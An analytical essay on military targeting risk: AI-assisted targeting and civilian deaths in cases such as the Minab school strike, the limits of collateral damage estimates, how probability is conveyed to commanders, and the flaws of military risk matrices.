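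This kind of comparison can't easily separate the effect of the software from other changes at the time, such as a change in the number of strikes. If each strike kills an average of 0.5 civilians, an increase from 20 strikes to 60 raises civilian deaths from 10 to 30, even if the software has no effect. Comparing deaths per strike corrects for the number of strikes, but not for every other change.

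*Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how the Pentagon also loosened its rules for Somalia in 2017. It lowered the threshold for drone strikes, let lower-ranking commanders authorize them, and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Suppose these changes alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.5 to 1, but the software reduced them by a fifth. The observed rate would then be 0.8, and the software would look harmful although it had saved lives. If the new rules alone would have raised the rate only to 0.6, an observed rate of 0.8 would mean that something else, possibly the software, had made strikes deadlier.

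To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes conducted without it under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used the software mainly for harder targets. Shabibi's evidence casts doubt on the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths.

In Somalia, US Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths, whereas Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed as many as 170 people, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, which cites the Guardian. The real number could lie between six and 170, because the military's count includes only cases it accepted and the Airwars figure is a maximum.

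The dispute over civilian deaths in Jamaame shows why the counts differ. The Guardian reported that US strikes there in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, including eight children. Africa Command confirmed strikes in the area on November 14 and 15 but said the evidence did not show that they had probably killed civilians, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. The command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths, but its count covered both airstrikes and ground fighting from November 16 to 18, so it does not show who was responsible.

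Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's contribution is clearer, the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, about 300 meters from the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone wrongly judged its occupants to be a threat.

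### Why a good model fails on the wrong building

The cases involve several kinds of error, and a better collateral model would correct only some of them.

| Error | Example | Would a better collateral model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people assumed in the building | Mosul, 2017 | Yes, if it had better data on occupancy |
| Unexpected second explosion | Mosul, 2017 | Partly, if the staff suspected explosives |
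| Civilians mistaken for a threat | Barisha, 2019, by Barakat's account | No |
| Outdated record of a building's use | Minab, Iran, 2026 | No |

Because CDE takes the identification as correct, a commander has to add the risk of a mistaken target herself. Let c be the expected number of civilian casualties if the target is military, q the probability that it is, and n the number of people inside it. If a mistaken target contains only civilians, and the strike would harm all of them, then

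expected civilian casualties = c + (1 − q)n.

For simplicity, c stands for the harm to neighbors whether or not the target is military, and CDE estimates only c. Suppose a building contains 150 people, no civilians are nearby, and the staff is 99% sure it is a military headquarters. The correct collateral estimate is zero, but the expected number of civilian casualties is 1.5. If the building turns out to be a school, the actual number is 150. Better blast tables would not change these figures.

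The risk adds up over a large campaign. If a commander strikes 1,000 targets and 99% of the identifications are right, ten are wrong. The collateral estimate could be zero for all ten, and she would have little reason to hesitate over any of them, because 99% confidence in each identification would be well calibrated.

### The Minab school

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting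 error of the century for children.

Sources give different death tolls. Bloomberg puts the total at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, an Iranian account, gives a toll of 168 but reports that the Minab prosecutor later listed 156 dead, among them 120 pupils aged 7 to 12, 26 teachers and seven parents. The investigative outlet Drop Site News also counted 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Because the last two counts agree, 156 is the best-supported figure, though Drop Site may have used official Iranian information. Bloomberg's count of children is slightly higher, perhaps because it includes some who were not pupils at the school.

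The evidence suggests that the missile hit where it was aimed, but that the target was chosen by mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided weapons hit the area and that their guidance and propulsion had not failed. TIME (2026) reports that experts found parts shown by Iranian state media to be consistent with a Tomahawk, although it could not verify where the parts came from. President Trump suggested that another country could have fired the missile, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible, as NPR confirmed.

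The school wasn't hard to identify. A Reuters investigation published by Aaj English, *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026), found that the school had a website with dozens of photographs of the children and that a wall painted with murals separated it from the base. Satellite images also showed a playground, sports markings and separate entrances.

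The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes how the military missed the changes at the site. Some had been visible for almost a decade. An intelligence analyst recorded some of them as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The recent images that the 2015 CDE instruction required would have shown the playground, but a viewer would have recognized it only if they had considered that the site might be a school.

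US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the demand for such a large attack had also reduced the time for checking them. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, but no one from Central Command's civilian-harm team did. Confidence that the site was military remained high throughout the review.

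If five reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of catching an error, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if they all rely on the same outdated database, their reviews aren't independent, and the fifth reviewer may add very little, just as an extra kill chain adds little when it shares a communications link with the others.

A collateral estimate would have contained the same mistake. An analyst who believed the school was an IRGC building would have looked for civilians near it and treated the people inside as part of the military target. The analyst would have had no reason to look up the population density for a school. The estimate the commander saw, if any, isn't publicly known.

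AI's role is still disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Maven helped process intelligence and prioritize targets, and some personnel expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people made the final decisions about what to attack.

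These accounts can all be true, because the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. According to Bloomberg, Palantir later added features to Maven that reexamine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject the target. They could have helped at Minab if they had had access to the analyst's 2019 note or to current images. But the change doesn't prove that the earlier version caused the error, and the claim of overreliance comes from anonymous officials describing a report that the Pentagon hasn't released.

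A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon began a full investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In September, UN investigators said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

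Officials told Bloomberg that by mid-October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. That deadline would have no effect while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was unfinished. 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional news site summarizing The Atlantic, reported on November 22 that the Pentagon still had not officially explained the strike.

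## How probability is put to a commander

Even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead a commander if she misunderstands what her staff means by it. The staff can express a probability in words, as a number or as a range, and each form can leave out something she needs to make the decision.

### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961, the CIA was planning to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The invasion failed within three days. According to a widely repeated account, the officer who drafted the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, or 25%, but a reader could easily have taken "a fair chance" to mean better than even.

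According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara said afterwards that the Chiefs had thought the chances of success "marginal", a word hardly clearer than "fair", but had still wanted to try.

The Chiefs' review was much more informative than its summary phrase. They expected the air attacks to succeed if the exiles achieved surprise and the CIA had correctly estimated Cuba's air defenses. They expected the landing to succeed against light opposition, but did not expect the supply plan to be adequate against determined resistance. Ultimate success would also require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. If each of these four conditions (surprise, a correct estimate of the air defenses, light opposition, and an uprising or reinforcements) had a 70% chance of holding when the ones before it held, all four would hold 24% of the time. That is close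 to the odds the drafter reportedly had in mind.

The Chiefs' "fair chance" also referred to a different landing, near the town of Trinidad. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, in March they chose the Bay of Pigs from three alternatives but said none was as feasible or as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan. Anyone who applied "fair chance" to the actual invasion was therefore more optimistic than the Chiefs.

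### Scales that tie words to numbers

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, ran into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

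Kent and a colleague drew up a scale. They began with 11 phrases, decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and reduced them to five:

| Kent's term | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

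Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". Colleagues whom he called "poets" objected that he was giving language a false precision and that many readers would ignore his definitions. He gave up hope of printing his scale of probability terms in every national estimate.

US intelligence agencies now have a binding scale. It is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms:

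| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales don't match. A 90% chance is "almost certain" on Kent's scale but "very likely" under the directive. Some of the directive's bands are also wide. "Likely", for example, covers 55% to 80%. Suppose planning software gives an attack on a coastal battery an 80% chance of success if the battery is at its reported site, and an intelligence officer says it is "likely" to be there. The overall chance of success could be anywhere from 44% to 64%, so the commander can't tell whether the attack is more likely to succeed or fail.

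A scale also works only if readers share its definitions. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compared the scales of the US National Intelligence Council, British Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel with scales based on evidence about what people take the words to mean. Readers understood the evidence-based scales better.

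The directive covers intelligence analysis, so it doesn't tell an operations staff how to state a plan's chance of success. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that US military doctrine told planners to maximize that chance but not necessarily to state it. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". That could have meant an 80% chance or a 20% chance, and Obama had to decide whether it justified sending them.

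### Likelihood and confidence

Two estimates of 70% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one staff bases its estimate on 140 successes in 200 recent attacks on similar batteries, and another on seven successes in ten. If the next two attacks fail, the first success rate drops to 69% and the second to 58%.

Suppose a commander receives two estimates that each give an attack a 70% chance of success, one based on ten attacks and the other on more evidence. The 70% is the *likelihood*, the chance that the event will happen. *Confidence* describes how well the evidence supports that figure. If the commander must decide immediately, both estimates give her the same chance of success. If she can wait, new information is more likely to change her mind about the estimate based on ten attacks. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) therefore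 argues that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far the estimate might shift.

The directive bases confidence on factors such as the quality and quantity of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" beside "unlikely" may confuse the two.

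Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences hasn't ended the confusion. A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, found that agencies disagreed about what confidence levels measured and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also notes that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. An analyst can reasonably call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but it makes no sense to call it almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

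### What a single figure leaves out

A list of assumptions can show the commander what to check. Suppose the attack on the battery has a 95% chance of success if the launchers are still where yesterday's images showed them, and a 20% chance if they have moved. If there is a two-thirds chance that they haven't moved, the overall chance is 70%. Locating the launchers with a drone would change that figure to 95% or 20%, so it might be worth delaying the attack for an hour to fly one. If she had only the 70% figure, she would have no reason to wait. The directive requires intelligence analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong.

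Giving a probability as a frequency can show the commander where it came from, if the staff say what they counted. "The attack succeeded in 700 of 1,000 simulated runs" and "35 of 50 raids on fixed radar sites succeeded last spring" both give 70%. The commander can tell that the first figure depends on a simulator. If she is given the second, she can object that her target is mobile and that the enemy has had months to adapt.

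A range is most useful for quantities such as losses, where an average can hide a small chance of disaster. A range around a probability is harder to interpret. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts can always condense such a range into a single figure without changing its logic. A commander who must decide now can treat "60% to 80%" as 70% if she has no reason to favor either end. She may still learn from the range that the figure could change, but she needs to know why the staff gave a range. The staff may have few past cases, its members may disagree, or the probability may depend mainly on whether the launchers have moved.

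### The case against numbers

Many intelligence officials have resisted numerical probabilities. In a 2015 guidance note, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. The usual objection is false precision. A commander who reads "65%" may mistake an analyst's judgment for a measurement and take risks she would otherwise have avoided. Critics also argue that people naturally think about uncertainty in words and make more errors when they have to use numbers.

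Friedman and colleagues tested whether stating probabilities as numbers makes people more willing to take risks. They gave 208 students at the National War College, most of them military officers, three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some students saw the probabilities in words and others saw the equivalent percentages, and all rated their support on a seven-point scale. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 1,458 people online, and one version of the hostage scenario to 199 students at Air University, another military school.

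Numbers made both the Air University group and the online group more cautious. In the Air University group, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the War College, support for the rescue fell by 0.92 points in the same version of the hostage scenario, but the average change across all the scenarios was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that numbers make officers reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers generally make them cautious.

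The hostage scenario suggests one reason for the difference. Analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive. A reader given the numbers can multiply them to get a 52% chance of success, which is less encouraging than "likely" and "very likely" sound. Friedman and colleagues did not establish whether readers reasoned this way or distrusted numerical judgments. More caution isn't always better, since hostages can also die while a commander waits.

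In a second experiment, the War College students estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The results gave the critics some support. Students who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used seven verbal terms, though other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. Those who used percentages also gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words.

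Most of the gap between words and numbers came from the worst estimators. Among the more accurate half of the students, the difference was not statistically significant. A staff could therefore use numbers, which are clearer, and train the people who produce them.

### Overconfidence among officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) suggests how much training they may need. Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four military education programs, and each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true.

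| Officials' judgment | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely | 57% |
| 10% likely | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence canceled out its value. The results for "almost certain" show that expressing an estimate in words doesn't eliminate overconfidence.

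The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A commander could check for this by asking one officer for a plan's chance of success and another for its chance of failure. If the answers are 75% and 35%, at least one is wrong.

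Friedman gave some officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. The officials who received it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. This is a worthwhile gain for two minutes' work, but 0.274 is still worse than the score they would have got by answering 50% every time. The study didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

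Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real operation, so the study measures their intuitions rather than the estimates a staff would produce after careful work. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. His advice to treat a judgment of 90% as closer to 60% is therefore reasonable for a colleague's quick opinion, but it could make a careful analyst's estimate less accurate. It also shouldn't be applied to a computer model, whose estimates may be either overconfident or underconfident.

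Critics of numbers also worry about *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. Friedman and colleagues suggest that an analyst who wants to express a little doubt may start at 100% and come down only to 95% or 90%, whereas "very likely" covers chances as low as 80%. Their results fit that explanation, but their experiments didn't test whether a commander who first sees 85% on a screen will stay too close to that figure when she later learns something new.

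Critics also expect analysts to protect themselves from blame by moving their numbers toward 50%, because they can't reinterpret "80%" later as they could "fair chance". In the experiment, people who used numbers did the opposite, but their careers didn't depend on the answers. Fear of blame could still make working analysts too cautious. Superiors will encourage this if they punish an analyst when a single event rated at 80% doesn't happen, even though that should occur one time in five.

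### The estimates on bin Laden's compound

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that estimates of the chance he was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", though according to other accounts he concluded that it was about 50–50.

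In an NPR interview carried by KUNC and WUSF (2014), Friedman argued that Obama, by settling on 50–50, had in effect given the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. He would have preferred analysts to present a weighted average and their confidence in it. The simple average of 40%, 60% and 95% is 65%, and giving the lowest figure less weight would raise it.

Obama complained that the discussion had offered "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay thinks this remark shows that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the odds were even. If Kay is right, an explanation of why the analysts disagreed might have answered Obama's complaint, but a better average of their estimates would not have.

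How to combine estimates depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose the odds are even before any evidence arrives, and two analysts each conclude that there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that a target is in a building. If both relied on the same intercepted call, the combined estimate is still 80%. If their evidence was independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance. A commander who receives 80% from three planning programs also needs to know what evidence they used, because they may all use the same intelligence database.

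A commander may not have to settle every disagreement between analysts. If one analyst puts the chance at 40% and another at 95%, and she would approve a raid at anything above 35%, her decision is the same either way. If she would require 70%, the difference matters, and she needs to know what each analyst believes about the evidence.

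## How risks are graded and who may accept them

A commander can accept a risk only if the decision isn't reserved for someone above her. The US military often determines who decides by using a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns a level, such as low or high, to each combination of probability and severity categories. Higher levels generally require approval from more senior people. But a matrix can grade a larger risk below a smaller one. It also grades each risk separately, so people may overlook the combined size of many small risks.

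### The Army's matrix

The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) applies to everything from combat to off-duty sports. A staff lists the hazards, which are conditions that could cause harm or make the mission fail, including the enemy. For each hazard it picks one of five probability categories and one of four severity categories, then finds the level in this matrix:

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
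|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The staff then plans *controls*, which are actions that remove a hazard or reduce its risk, and grades the hazard again. The commander decides whether to accept the residual risk, which remains after the controls. The Army cautions that this second grade is valid only if forces carry out the controls.

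"Catastrophic" covers death, complete mission failure and "unacceptable collateral damage", so one death and a hundred deaths fall into the same category. The wording on collateral damage is also circular, because the staff must decide whether the harm to civilians is acceptable before it can grade the risk that the commander is supposed to accept or reject.

The Army gives a number for only two of the probability categories. A "frequent" hazard will cause harm given about 500 exposures, and a "likely" one given about 1,000. These benchmarks suit accidents better than battles. In the coastal battery example, the three plans had a 15%, 20% and 45% chance of failure. All three would fail far more often than once in 500 attempts, so a staff that used the benchmark would grade every plan "frequent" and "catastrophic", which makes the risk extremely high. A staff that used the ordinary meaning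 of the words might call 15% "occasional" and 45% "likely", which would make the risk high for the 15% plan and extremely high for the 45% plan. The 15% plan's grade, and perhaps which officer has to approve it, would therefore depend on how the staff interpreted the probability categories.

Under the Army's manual, a commander sets a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk she is willing to accept, and tells her subordinates what it is, instead of the manual assigning a rank to each level of risk. Anyone who can't reduce a risk to within that tolerance must pass the decision up to the next level of command. The person who approves the risk should also have the resources to carry out the controls. A general who can lend a surveillance drone, for example, can reduce a risk that a captain could only accept or refuse.

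Local policies add details. For instance, a U.S. Army (2019) pamphlet for units in Europe has a separate scheme for who may accept the risk of departing from a safety standard.

### The matrix for equipment

Engineers and program offices grade hazards in equipment and software under a different standard, MIL-STD-882E. The current edition is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A presentation published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, reproduces its matrix. The probability ranges below come from older guidance and apply to the life of a single item:

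| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (more than 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

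Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the level of a risk determines who can accept it. A program manager can accept medium and low risks, a program executive officer can accept serious ones, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept high ones. Since March 2007, the responsible official has had to accept a risk before the program exposes people or equipment to it.

If a program could move the line between serious and high risk, it could choose who approves its risks. The standard therefore requires programs to use its categories and matrix unless they get formal approval for an alternative, according to a U.S. Air Force presentation (2014).

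The boundaries between categories have a weak basis. According to another presentation published by NDIA, a committee chose the numbers. It had too few categories to make each boundary a tenth of the one before, so it skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable.

### The joint manual

For larger questions, such as whether the military can carry out a national strategy, commands use a method from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016). It has four levels of probability and four of consequence, from "minor" to "extreme", although the manual notes that data suggest five levels would probably be better. There is no level for zero probability, because the cost of removing the last bit of risk may be enormous.

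The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023) kept this approach in a later edition, which has since been replaced. An event that is very likely but minor and one that is very unlikely but extreme both rate as "moderate", so the Joint Chiefs told staffs to report the probability and consequence along with the level. Their example describes a "significant" risk to mission from a "likely" attack within 8 to 12 months with a "major" consequence, defined as 5 to 10 casualties and $20 million to $30 million in lost property. A commander who reads that statement can at least dispute the casualty estimate, which she couldn't do if she saw only the word "significant".

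The joint method calls for a decision "at the appropriate level of responsibility" and treats acceptance as a matter of judgment, without assigning a rank to each level of risk. In the 2016 edition, the Joint Chiefs wrote that most quantification "serves to bound, not measure risk".

The manual also lets a decision maker *transfer* a risk, which means changing who bears it, or when or where they bear it. In the battery example, a commander who chooses the missile salvo over the crewed aircraft moves the danger from her aircrews to civilians. If her staff graded only the risk to force, the salvo would appear to reduce risk.

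Whatever their value for national strategy, the terms "risk to mission" and "risk to force" help a commander choose among plans because they separate harms that a single grade would merge. She also needs a term for harm to civilians. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making* argues, by contrast, that "risk to mission" and "risk to force" are legacy terms or fallacies that serve no purpose in strategic competition.

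### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the mathematical defects of risk matrices. The simplest matrix has two categories for probability and two for loss, with each scale running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. It grades a risk as high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.95 is graded medium, because its probability is just under the boundary. Its expected loss is 0.45 × 0.95, or 0.43. A risk with a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.55 is graded high, although its expected loss is only 0.30. A commander who dealt with the high risk first would start with the one that has the smaller expected loss.

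Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose that each risk on a list has a probability and a loss that add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability and loss of 0.375 each has an expected loss of 0.14 and is graded low. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.07 and is graded medium. On this list, every risk graded low has a larger expected loss than every risk graded medium.

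Larger matrices have the same problem. Suppose one flaw has a 9 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing one person. The equipment standard classes both as catastrophic, but it grades the first as serious because its probability is "remote" and the second as high because its probability is "occasional". The first flaw carries 45 times as many expected deaths (0.09 versus 0.002), yet it gets the lower grade and goes to a less senior official for approval.

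Matrices also have poor resolution. Two catastrophic flaws in the "remote" category get the same grade even if one is nearly a thousand times as likely as the other.

A matrix's categories can also be ambiguous. An older Army table, *Mishap Risk Management Process Probability Categories*, defines a "likely" event as one that will occur several times in the life of an item, with a probability between 1% and 10% over that life. But an event with less than a 10% chance of happening at all can't be expected to happen several times. Readers may therefore grade the same event differently, depending on whether they go by the words or the numbers.

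Severity is hard to grade when the outcome could vary widely. In the earlier example, a strike has a 10% chance of killing ninety people in a shelter and otherwise kills nobody. A staff that grades the most probable outcome will call the harm negligible, and a staff that grades the worst one will call it catastrophic. An officer who wants to keep the decision at her own level has a reason to prefer the lower grade, and she can choose it without writing anything false.

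### The case for matrices

Defenders of matrices reply that nobody should treat a grade as a measurement. Filling in a matrix makes a staff go through the hazards in order, gives everyone a shared vocabulary and shows when to call a superior. The Army says the risk level isn't an absolute measure of danger and that experience counts for more than "any set of alphanumeric codes". The Joint Chiefs advised staffs to picture a risk on the chart as an ellipse instead of a precise point.

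This is a good defense for hazards such as an icy road or an unsecured load, because nobody has exact probabilities for them and a rough grade is enough to prompt a check. It is weaker when the grade decides who has the authority to accept the risk. Grading a risk one level too low can keep it from reaching a superior, who then can't apply her experience to it.

The defense is also weaker when planning software has already calculated a number. If a program estimates a 15% chance of failure for one plan and 45% for another but labels both "extremely high", it hides the difference the commander needs to see. The numbers may be wrong, but converting them into categories doesn't correct them.

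A *loss curve* keeps more of the information. It shows the chance that losses will reach or exceed each possible amount. These two imaginary strikes each have nine expected civilian deaths:

| Civilian deaths | Strike on a street where about nine people are always present | Strike on a building that may contain a crowded shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 20 or more | almost 0% | 10% |
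| 90 or more | almost 0% | 10% |

A superior can use the curve to assign authority, for example by letting subordinates approve only strikes with less than a 1% chance of killing 20 or more civilians. The decision about the shelter would then go up to her. She would need a second limit for smaller death tolls, since the strike on the street would pass the first despite being almost certain to kill people.

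A loss curve is only as accurate as the model used to produce it. The small chance of a very large loss is often the most important part of the curve, but it is also the part a staff has the fewest past cases to estimate from. If nobody knows that the shelter exists, the curve won't account for it.

### Many small risks

Suppose planning software divides an operation into 200 tasks, each with a 1% chance of causing grave harm to civilians. If the tasks are independent, the chance that none causes such harm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 87%, and the expected number of tasks that do is two.

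If 20 junior leaders each carry out ten of the tasks, each leader faces a chance of about 10%. All 20 might reasonably accept that, even if none of them would have accepted the 87% chance for all 200 tasks together.

The calculation changes if the tasks share a weakness. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the map of civilian buildings is badly wrong, in which case all 200 tasks cause grave harm, and otherwise none do. The chance of at least one grave event is now only 1%, but the expected number is still two, because a bad map would cause 200 events at once. Whoever accepts the total risk needs to know what weaknesses the tasks share as well as how many tasks there are.

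U.S. Army doctrine gives only general guidance on combining risks. A mission's overall risk must be at least as high as its highest single risk, and a commander can raise it further. She may, for example, rate a mission medium risk even though every hazard in it is low. The Army gives no formula for how many low risks make a medium one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise said that assessors "may" link separate risks to see their combined effect, and warned that the total can be higher than the sum of the individual risks.

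A risk's grade can also depend on whether the staff assesses a single item or a whole fleet. Since an earlier edition, the equipment standard's probability ranges have applied to a single item. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 9 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fault during its life, the hazard is "remote" for any one drone, but the chance that at least one drone will have such a fault is 59%. The older Army table had separate descriptions for a single item and a fleet, which helped its users see the difference.

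Mosaic warfare uses many small units, and each task order includes a risk tolerance. These limits apply to single tasks, so they don't cap the total risk across the plan. The commander who issued all the orders is the natural person to accept that total, since her authority covers every task. The software could add up the risks for her before she approves the plan.

Once the operation begins, the commander may lose track of the total risk. If jamming cuts off part of the force, as Clark and colleagues expect, software in the isolated group could keep assigning tasks that are each within the risk tolerance, without counting what other groups are doing.

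She could give each group a fixed share of the total risk before it loses contact. If the tasks are independent and she wants to keep the overall chance of a grave event to about 10%, she can allow ten tasks with a 1% chance each. If she needs all 200 tasks, the chance for each must be no more than about 1 in 1,900. A group that had used up its share would have to stop or find a way to reach her. Because such small probabilities are hard to check, limiting the number of tasks may be safer.

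### Acceptance in advance

A commander who allocates shares of risk accepts it in advance. She sets a limit, and subordinates or software may take any risk below it without asking her. The casualty cutoff in the 2015 collateral damage procedure worked similarly. In case-by-case acceptance, she reviews each plan and decides whether to accept its risk.

Accepting risk in advance lets a force act when it has no time or no way to ask for approval. It can also make decisions more consistent, because the same limit applies whether the commander is tired or rested.

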